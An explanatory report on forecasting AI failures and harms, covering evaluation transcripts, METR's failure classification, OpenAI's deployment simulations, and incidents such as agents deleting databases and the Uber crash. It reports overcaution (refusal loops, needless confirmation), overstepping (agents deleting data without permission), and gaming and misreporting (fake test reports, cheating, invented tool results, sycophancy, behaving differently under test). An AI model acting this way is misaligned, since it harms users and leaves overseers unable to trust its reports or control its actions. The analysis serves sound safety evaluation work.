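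The institute's 6,390 transcripts came from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a hacker proves success by finding a hidden piece of text. Nine models from two developers, labelled A and B, made ten attempts at each of 71 exercises. Each model's score was the share of exercises it solved at least once. The newest model from each developer scored 55%, two to four times the scores of models from early 2024.

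A plot of transcript lengths revealed a problem with a model called B4. About 30% of its transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typically submitted this refusal as its answer, then resubmitted it when the system marked it wrong. It used the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

How much the refusals distort B4's score depends on how they were spread across exercises. Suppose B4 solves an exercise half the time when it tries. If it refuses 30% of attempts at random, it has about a 99% chance of solving the exercise at least once in ten attempts. But if it refuses all ten attempts, it scores zero on that exercise regardless of its ability.

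The evidence points towards the second pattern. B4 hardly used its programming tools on seven of the ten exercises that no model solved. The institute concluded that it couldn't comment on whether B4 could solve tasks it hadn't attempted.

B4's low score on hacking exercises may understate the danger it poses in the hands of a criminal. Someone who found a wording that avoided the refusals might find the model much better at hacking than its score suggests. The institute did not repeat the test with the refusals removed, so the size of the difference is unknown.

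Other models failed in their own ways. A4 kept switching between approaches, while B1 got stuck repeating the same actions. A1, B2 and B3 often stopped working and wrote long messages of resignation, one of which began "My dearest friend". These patterns might help predict how each model fails at other long tasks, but the institute studied only hacking exercises.

The institute was wise to use several methods, because their results differed for B5. An automated scan of ten unsolved exercises found almost no refusals by B5, but a keyword search found a standard refusal phrase in 10% of its transcripts and a warning about the developer's usage policy in 31%. The institute acknowledges that it only spot-checked the scan's labels and measured the extent of most problems roughly.

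### Spurious, real and tradeoff failures

B4's refusals might disappear with a little elicitation, evaluators' term for using better prompts, tools or training to bring out the best performance a model is capable of. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published guidelines for deciding which failures to discount. Under these guidelines, evaluators first improve the agent on practice tasks, then run it on a separate final test and sort the remaining failures into three kinds.

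| Kind of failure | Example | How to score it in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A software bug cuts off part of the task instructions | Fix the problem and rerun the task, correct it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Count it as a failure, after an honest attempt to cure such failures on the practice tasks |
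| Tradeoff | The agent checks every step so carefully that it uses up its token budget | Either treat it as spurious, or try to cure it on the practice tasks and count what remains as a failure |

A spurious failure has a fix that works for nearly all tasks, whereas fixing a tradeoff helps with some tasks and may hurt others. An agent told to check its work less, for example, will make more mistakes elsewhere. METR suggests identifying spurious habits by asking whether an attentive person without specialist knowledge could spot and correct them. The habit should also recur in the same direction. If a model always assumes tasks are easier than they are, the failure is spurious, but if it misjudges them in both directions, the failure is real.

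Classifying failures as spurious or real can change a score considerably. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 tasks, and evaluators judge that 20 of its failures are spurious, caused by refusals or bugs, and 30 are real. Counting the spurious failures as successes raises the score from 50% to 70%, while excluding them raises it to 62.5% (50 of 80). The 70% figure assumes that the agent would otherwise have solved all 20 tasks, which is unlikely. But when the purpose is to detect dangerous abilities, overestimating them is usually safer than underestimating them.

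One use of a model's failures is to forecast what it could do after small fixes, which matters because other people may make those fixes. For example, someone who steals a model can train it to stop refusing requests. In *MASLab* (2025), 57% of a multi-agent system's failures on a set of mathematics problems were formatting errors that prevented it from giving a final answer. METR's guidelines treat failure to follow a simple format as spurious. Fixing the formatting would make the system more capable, although not every repaired answer would be right.

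METR has since applied the idea to new models. In 2025 it estimated that GPT-5 could complete about half of software tasks that take a person 2 hours and 17 minutes. Excluding spurious failures raised the estimate by about 18%, to 2 hours and 41 minutes.

According to a July 2026 eWeek article, METR's June estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures. If they counted as successes, it was more than 270 hours, beyond the range in which METR trusts its test. Someone had to read the transcripts, or have a model read them, to identify the cheating. A deployer then has to decide which estimate to use, and can't do that from the success rate alone.

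METR described the original scheme as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not run a full evaluation with it, or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure behave as expected. METR also warned that evaluators will overestimate a model if they wrongly call its failures spurious, and underestimate it if they overlook an easy fix.

A proper test would label failures first, put equal effort into fixing each kind, and then count how many disappeared. The guidelines suggest having a second team try to improve the model's score, and later comparing the forecast with what the model achieved.

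Later results support part of the scheme. Kirgis and colleagues collected several cases in which small repairs revealed hidden ability:

- Transluce raised performance on a hacking test by 10% by installing missing software packages.
- Epoch AI, a research group, found that better surrounding software raised leading models' performance on SWE-bench by as much as 20%.
- A scoring bug in METR's own tests had lowered the measured performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

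These cases confirm that some failures are easy to remove. They don't show how often evaluators can identify such failures in advance, because researchers are more likely to publish a repair that worked than one that didn't. They also provide little evidence about the other half of the forecast, that "real" failures will resist the same amount of effort.

### Passing code that maintainers would reject

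Successful runs can hide problems too. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes to accept into open-source projects, reviewed 296 code changes that AI agents had written for 95 SWE-bench problems. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

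The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before, and they approved only 68%. To adjust for the reviewers' strictness, METR divided agents' acceptance rates by this figure. If maintainers would accept an agent's changes for 34% of the problems, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have accepted about half of the changes that passed the automated tests. Averaged over five models, their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated test score, or about 35 points below without the adjustment.

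The maintainers gave a reason for most rejections. Some changes were badly written or ignored the project's standards, some broke other parts of the code, and some did not solve the problem. A company that accepts any change passing its tests would find out about the last two kinds only when something stopped working.

These reasons show differences between models that are missing from the test scores. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the tests with almost the same number of changes, 61 and 60, but GPT-5's code was substantially worse than the Anthropic models' code. Claude Opus 4 also passed more often than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had 51 passing changes, but maintainers would have accepted hardly any more of its work. Many of its changes passed tests that the older model's changes had failed, but the code was poor.

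METR cautions against reading the result as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Better prompts might prevent many of the complaints about style, which would make them spurious failures or tradeoffs in METR's terms. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The maintainers' decisions were also hypothetical, so the study measured whether experts would accept the code, not what happened when somebody used it.

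The gap between passing tests and passing review may be wider for bigger jobs. METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes an earlier study in which an agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review. That study covered only 18 tasks, and METR's own staff reviewed the code. The human solutions to its tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later SWE-bench study. Deployers who plan to give agents large projects therefore have more reason to have someone read the code than the SWE-bench results alone suggest.

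## Forecasts checked against deployed models

The maintainers in METR's study judged code that nobody went on to use. Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts against what released models did in use, for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. Their method, called deployment simulation, replays old conversations with a new model:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and delete everything that came after each one.
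2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Write fixed instructions that tell a language model how to recognise each kind, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model, and compare the results with the forecast.

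The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made blind, and those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were reconstructed afterwards. Eleven of the 20 kinds of failure involve content that OpenAI forbids, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to be working in the background.

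The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out ChatGPT Enterprise, coding agents, other companies' software built on OpenAI's models, and any conversation with an attached file. The simulation also stops after one reply, so it misses failures that develop over several turns. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

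### Past failures as a forecast

Developers often test a new model on prompts that earlier models failed on. OpenAI builds its set, called Challenging Prompts, from real conversations in which its models responded badly. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that model, states that error rates on these prompts are "not representative of average production traffic".

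GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the challenging prompts about harassment, but produced harassment in only about 63 of 100,000 replies in real use. Dividing every score by the same number wouldn't correct the forecasts, because the order of the categories also changes. On Challenging Prompts, GPT-5.4 failed about 2.5 times as often on graphic violence as on sexual content, but in real use forbidden sexual content was eight times as common as forbidden violence.

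Williams and colleagues therefore gave Challenging Prompts the easier task of predicting only whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. In cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13 (54%), hardly better than chance.

These 13 cases come from seven kinds of misbehaviour over three releases, and one kind, extremism, accounts for much of the gap. No model failed any of the challenging prompts about extremism, so the score was 0% every time and predicted no change, which counted as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation predicted 9 of 10 cases correctly and Challenging Prompts predicted 7 of 10. If smaller changes count too, the results are 17 of 24 and 16 of 24.

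The extremism result still shows that testing on past failures can't detect new ones once a developer has fixed those in the collection. Extremist replies in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while the test score stayed at 0%.

To forecast rates from Challenging Prompts, the researchers fitted a line for each kind of misbehaviour, using the three earlier models:

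log(rate in real use) = α × log(failure rate on Challenging Prompts) + β

The simulation forecast GPT-5.4's failures better than the formula, which used the model's test results, for six of the nine kinds of failure that Challenging Prompts covers. The formula's fit was fragile because each line was fitted to only three models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the challenging prompts about non-violent crime, so the formula predicted 0.7 failures of this kind per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 11.4.

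Nobody used the content of the failures to make a forecast, so these results don't show that it predicts risk poorly. A grader counted failures in both sets of conversations, which differed in how the researchers had chosen them. The study shows that a collection of past failures is a poor basis for estimating rates, but it didn't test whether an expert who read the same failures could predict harm. It also didn't measure harm, since a forbidden reply counted the same whether or not it hurt anyone.

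Reading the failed responses can at least correct a misleading failure rate. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the failure rate on challenging prompts about hate rose from 5.7% for GPT-5.4 to 13.2% for GPT-5.5. Staff investigated and found that the higher rate came from requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's policies allow. Anyone forecasting from the rate alone would have expected a surge in hateful replies.

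### Assuming that nothing changes

A simpler rival is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the previous one. Deployment simulation was not significantly better than this. To compare the two, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed result. If a forecast gives a behaviour probability p, and the behaviour occurs in K of N replies, then:

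score = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

Lower scores are better. The simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average was slightly worse. If neither method were better, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation 66% of the time (p = 0.66).

The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
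|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple, which a developer relying on the previous rate would have missed. It also predicted that invented facts would fall by half, but they became more common. This error and the one for calculator hacking outweighed the simulation's advantage on false claims about tools. With invented facts alone excluded, the simulation would have been more accurate overall than the previous rate, so the overall result depends heavily on one or two kinds of failure.

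Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, across the three releases. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous model's rates. The median error is a factor of roughly 1.5 for both.

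The researchers argue that the simulation is most useful when rates change. Its forecast was closer than the previous rate for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. However, grouping the kinds this way guarantees that the previous rate does badly in the first group and well in the second. The grouping also depends on the outcomes, and a developer about to release a model doesn't know which rates will change.

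The results also shifted as the researchers revised their work. Their first forecasts, registered before release, did not significantly beat either rival (p = 0.64 against the previous rates and 0.13 against Challenging Prompts). In April 2026, after the release but before they had seen the outcomes, they made the simulation more realistic, and the p-values fell to 0.20 and 0.006. They later found two mistakes in the rival forecasts, including a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting both mistakes raised the p-values to their final values of 0.66 and 0.047. Because the researchers made these corrections after seeing the outcomes, they don't treat the 0.047 as confirmation that the simulation beats Challenging Prompts.

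One release later, the simulation of GPT-5.5 suggested another increase in invented facts. OpenAI suspected that the software that removes personal details from conversations had caused false positives, and planned to investigate. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi objected that a developer without time to investigate such flaws has to assume the worst. That rule is sensible for deciding whether to release a model, but forecasts based on it would usually be too high.

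### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do a sum while behaving as though it had searched for information. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, so no collection of earlier models' failures would have included it. Williams and colleagues later simulated the release of GPT-5.1 using conversations with GPT-5. Their automated audit detected calculator hacking in the simulated replies, so OpenAI could have known about it before release.

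The researchers had to read replies to discover this kind of failure, because it wasn't yet on a list of failures to count. To forecast its rate, they then had to write instructions for recognising it and apply them to a representative sample. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was still 21 times too low, whereas using the previous model's rate as the forecast would have been only about three times too low. A developer who trusted the simulation would have thought the problem was nearly solved, when its rate had roughly tripled.

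To find the source of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so that any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation rather than from a change in what users asked. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they ran the model through different software from the kind ChatGPT uses, a problem they have since corrected. Calculator hacking may have been especially sensitive to this difference because it depends on a working browser tool.

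The audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues used this result to estimate an upper limit on how common an undetected kind could be, assuming that the audit detects any kind that appears at least ten times. A kind with a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 conversations should appear about 20 times in the audit, and has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there are at most ten unknown kinds, the chance that the audit missed any this common is at most 5%.

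The assumption that the audit never misses such a kind of misbehaviour is the weak point, because calculator hacking is the only case that supports it. An experiment with a different monitor, which watches coding agents inside OpenAI, gives some reason to doubt it. OpenAI reports that researchers removed one kind of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions, then checked how it rated real examples of that kind. All the examples had a severity of 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. The monitor rated 95% of them at least 2, but fewer than half at 3. Human reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so they would probably not have seen more than half of the severe failures of an unlisted kind.

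In July 2026, OpenAI reported no calculator hacking in its simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. By then the simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's known rates of dishonest and similar behaviour with a median error of 1.5, so this result deserves more trust than the forecast for GPT-5.4 did. But OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it called a fair check of its earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts "infeasible". Developers who keep improving a forecasting method may never build a record of its accuracy unless they also keep running the old version.

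### Replaying public conversations

Outside evaluators can't usually see a developer's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 WildChat conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

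Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. Forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour related to agents' work, such as misreporting tool results, than for the others. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting, so the data offered few opportunities for such failures.

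Even so, GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking in these old conversations about as often as it had in real use. An outside evaluator could have discovered the behaviour from public data, but the same data would have given poor forecasts of most other tool-use failures.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four developers by how often GPT-5.4, acting as judge, found anything wrong in their WildChat replies. For 11 of the models, they compared this ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. Both may mostly reflect common faults, such as poor judgment about when to refuse, rather than the rare, serious ones that Petri targets. To check the rankings against real use, each developer would have to count failures in its own private conversations.

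### Models that recognise a test

A forecast can also be wrong because a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of tasks it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises the test three times out of four, evaluators will measure a rate of 0.5%, a quarter of the true one. Reading the failures would also mislead evaluators, because the transcripts would not include any behaviour the model avoids in tests. The error can also go the other way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) points out that a model may act carelessly because it wrongly believes nothing around it is real.

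Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested. They asked separate copies of the model to judge whether a transcript came from a test, and used monitors to search GPT-5.2's reasoning for signs of this awareness.

| Source of the transcripts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions a test of the model's alignment | Reasoning considers how others oversee or grade it |
|---|---|---|---|
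| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

(Reward hacking means earning a high score by a route the developers didn't intend.)

The figures in the first column exaggerate the problem. A copy of GPT-5.2 classifying a transcript can rely on obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py, but these clues may never enter a model's reasoning while it does the task. On SWE-bench, GPT-5.2's reasoning never mentioned an alignment test, although its copies classified every transcript as a test. The tests for scheming are more worrying, because GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test unprompted in more than a quarter of them.

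Test awareness probably doesn't explain why Challenging Prompts did badly, since those prompts also come from real conversations. Williams and colleagues showed that the simulation removes most signs of test awareness, at least for GPT-5.2, but they didn't measure how much of any forecast's error was due to it.

The difference between simulated and real conversations returned with a newer model. In a simulation of coding work inside OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did in 2.8% of the same tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records. Several models had produced those records, so Astra may simply be more inclined to mention tests than those models were.

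### Severe actions by coding agents

The simulations of coding work also bear more directly on harm, because a monitor rates the severity of each action. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Across 54,218 tasks, OpenAI counted 34 flags at severity 3 or above for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference was just as large in tasks where neither model showed signs of awareness.

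The agents in these simulations can't be allowed to act on live systems because they could cause the damage being forecast. Instead, OpenAI has another language model make up the response to each command, using a copy of the original code and records of past responses. To test how realistic the simulations were, OpenAI asked a model to pick the real transcript from a pair. The model wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the code and records and 49.5% of the time with them, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell the two apart.

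The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more severity 3 actions than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, had taken. OpenAI then saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's use of Sol. In one case, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work may have been lost.

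This is some evidence that forecasts of severe actions can be accurate after deployment. It is weaker evidence than the blinded test of GPT-5.4, because some of the replayed work came from an earlier version of Sol that OpenAI's staff were already using. Also, the severity ratings are a language model's judgment of each action and don't measure actual harm.

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 had the same severity 3 rate, 0.01%, but GPT-5.5 committed slightly more minor violations. To find out why, OpenAI grouped the flagged transcripts by the user's situation and the agent's harmful action, and people reviewed the groups. GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, and acted when the user had only asked a question.

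The first of these habits resembles Sol's deletions one release later, but it may not have been a warning of them. Sol is a different model, and the resemblance is easy to see only now that both are known. OpenAI could test such guesses by having reviewers record, before each release, which minor habits they expect to become severe.

### Failures too rare to replay

A failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear among 700,000, and the forecast will then be close to zero. If it does appear once, the forecast will be one in 700,000, about 14 times too high. A service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit would notice a new kind of failure at ten examples, and researchers would have to replay 100 million conversations to expect that many.

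One suggestion is to sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for it. Suppose a failure happens only when an agent controls a database, which is the case in one conversation in 1,000. If the failure occurs in one in 10,000 of those conversations, replaying 100,000 of them should produce about ten examples. Dividing the measured rate by 1,000 gives the rate across all conversations. Extreme value forecasting is another option if researchers already know which behaviour to measure.

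The first approach requires knowing which conversations are risky. Past failures can help identify them, even though they are a poor guide to overall rates. After one destructive run by an agent such as D, evaluators could replay thousands of database sessions. Neither approach will help much if the danger comes with a new ability. When a company first lets an agent make payments, for example, there are no old conversations in which an agent could have paid the wrong person.

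## Accidents and the near misses that came before them

OpenAI's simulations used a language model to judge how severe an action was. Accident records document the harm itself, and investigators who work backwards from an accident often find earlier failures that look related. Those failures help forecast accidents only if someone could have distinguished them from harmless ones at the time.

### An update that felt slightly off

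In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release.

The standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the experts who talk to each new model before release said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

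Users' approval was misleading because people often like being flattered. OpenAI believes that a new training signal in the update, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, helped cause the problem. The A/B test also relied on such ratings, so a model could score better by flattering users more.

The testers' unease was justified but vague. Some were worried about tone and style, and the hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had discussed it as a risk for some time. OpenAI gives no figures on how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. The more often they object to good updates, the weaker the evidence that an objection provides of a bad one. OpenAI could measure how often this happens by recording the testers' verdicts before every release.

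The company now plans to let such judgments block a release even when the A/B results are good. It is also adding tests for sycophancy, and their scores may reveal this fault next time. The review describes risks to users' mental health but doesn't measure any injury, so the case is better evidence about predicting bad behaviour than about predicting harm.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies, although Lemkin had repeatedly told it not to change anything.

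Lemkin complained about Replit shortly before he reported that it had deleted his production database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) recounts that on 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. The next day he complained that it had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had lied about a unit test. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates the complaint to 17 July.

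The agent's fake test reports gave only weak grounds for expecting it to delete a database, which is a different kind of failure. They were a better guide to what it did after the deletion, when it told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that nobody could restore it. He tried anyway and recovered the data. Someone who had learned from the fake reports to distrust the agent's account of its own work would have known to check.

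But the false claim may have had a different cause from the fake reports. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents, so it may have had no information about the recovery system.

The amount of damage depended heavily on how Replit had set up the app. Testing and live use shared a single database, which Lemkin had not realised, so a destructive command during development reached real records. Fortune (2025) reported Masad's announcement that Replit would automatically keep test and live databases separate. With that change, the same mistake by the same agent should destroy only test data.

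Most of the public evidence comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, though Masad confirmed the deletion. The evidence doesn't include the number of other users who received fabricated reports but never lost a database. A forecaster would need that number to judge how serious a warning the reports were.

A similar accident in April 2026 can be compared with evidence published before it. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of the software company PocketOS. In 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), Jake Cooper, the head of PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, said the agent had an access token with full permissions and had used an old command that lacked Railway's usual delay before deletion. Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of Cooper hearing about it. It has since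 extended the delay to more kinds of deletion, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

Two months earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 had reported both test scores and individual failures. The scores were mostly encouraging. Across more than 100 realistic coding scenarios, Opus 4.6 was more careful about destructive actions than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, it cheated in 50% of cases, compared with 55% for Opus 4.5. When the instructions discouraged cheating, the rates fell to 23% for Opus 4.6 and 35% for Opus 4.5.

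The individual failures were more worrying. In one case, Opus 4.6 used an access token that it had identified as another person's. In another, it suspected that one process was broken and shut down all of the user's processes. It also destroyed a user's existing changes in a Git repository. In tests where it operated software through a graphical interface, it took more unapproved shortcuts than earlier models, even when its instructions discouraged them. Anthropic judged that none of these problems reached a concerning level.

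These incidents resemble the PocketOS deletion much more closely than the scores do, but they don't prove the scores wrong. A model can be more careful than its predecessor and still cause an accident once enough people use it, and a single accident can't show which of the two models deletes more databases. Anthropic's staff had also submitted hundreds of observations, and outside testers had noticed other oddities, such as unexpected changes of language. A reader in February had reason to worry about destructive actions in general but could not have estimated how often they would cause a serious loss.

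### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had recorded. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

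| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
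| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. When the software finally detected the danger, it held off braking for a second, a delay Uber had added out of concern about false alarms. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

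The cause of this failure was fairly easy to confirm, unlike the causes of many language model failures. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history and to account for people crossing the road anywhere. In a simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

The fault could have appeared in the logs of earlier trips without causing an accident. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Searching the logs for objects near the car's path that the software repeatedly reclassified might have revealed the problem. But the investigation did not establish how often this reclassification had happened before, so it is unknown how clear the warning would have been.

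In the year and a half before the fatal crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. In two more, passers-by vandalised a test car. In one of the last two, a test car hit a bent post that stuck out into its lane, and in the other, an operator hit a parked car while avoiding oncoming traffic. None resembled the fatal crash, so a forecast based on the total would mostly have predicted more rear-end collisions.

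Five days before Herzberg's death, Robbie Miller, a manager who worked on Uber's self-driving trucks, emailed executives a warning about the test cars. Fortune (2018) reported his claim that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February. That is a much higher rate than the NTSB's figures imply, perhaps because the NTSB counted only crashes in self-driving mode.

According to MyJoyOnline, the email also described near misses. One car had driven several metres along a sidewalk, and another had avoided a crash only because a vehicle in the next lane swerved. A car driving along a sidewalk could easily kill someone, but if the sidewalk is empty, the incident may cause no damage and never enter a crash count. Miller complained that senior managers left the logs of such incidents unread for days or weeks. Packt reports that when he asked for an investigation of an earlier near miss,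 he was told that "incidents like that happen all of the time". If so, that was a reason to investigate sooner, because each incident could have killed someone.

Uber also had evidence that its operators weren't always watching the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy. It seldom checked the videos from inside the cars, usually did so only after someone reported a problem, and kept no record of checks that found nothing. So 18 was a minimum, and nobody could calculate a rate without knowing the number of checks.

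On her last trip, the operator was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and did no harm. It happened about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road.

A better success rate can make this kind of inattention worse. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing an automated system's failures when the failures are rare. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake on one trip in 100, and its operator misses a tenth of these mistakes. One trip in 1,000 will then include a mistake that nobody corrects. If engineers reduce the car's mistakes to one trip in 1,000, but the operator becomes complacent and misses 40% of them, one trip in 2,500 will include an uncorrected mistake. The tenfold reduction in the car's mistakes would then reduce uncorrected mistakes by a factor of only 2.5.

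### Heinrich's ratio

Workplace safety specialists have argued for decades about whether minor accidents predict fatal ones. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published the best-known answer in 1931. He wrote that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury.

If the ratio of minor to major injuries were fixed, a company could forecast its major injuries by counting the minor ones, and could halve the major injuries by halving the minor ones. If the same were true of AI agents, that would favour the success rate as a predictor of risk, since halving all failures would also halve the disasters.

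Later specialists couldn't check Heinrich's figures because his original records had disappeared. They also found that between the early 1990s and 2010, the US rate of workplace injuries of all kinds fell much faster than the rate of deaths, which could not have happened if the ratio of injuries to deaths were fixed.

An overall ratio can hide large differences between kinds of accident. Suppose a factory has 1,000 minor incidents a year. Of these, 800 are small cuts, and one in 100,000 such cuts is fatal. The other 200 are falls from a height or close calls with moving vehicles, and one in 500 of these is fatal. The factory should expect about 0.41 deaths a year, 0.40 of them from the falls and close calls. If better gloves prevent 500 of the cuts, the incident count falls by half, but expected deaths fall by only about 1%.

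This reasoning led researchers to look for serious-injury precursors, meaning incidents that could have killed or permanently disabled someone in slightly different circumstances. In a study of seven large companies around 2010, the safety consultancy BST judged that only about a fifth of the less serious injuries had this potential. Many companies now record such incidents separately and investigate them as thoroughly as they would a death.

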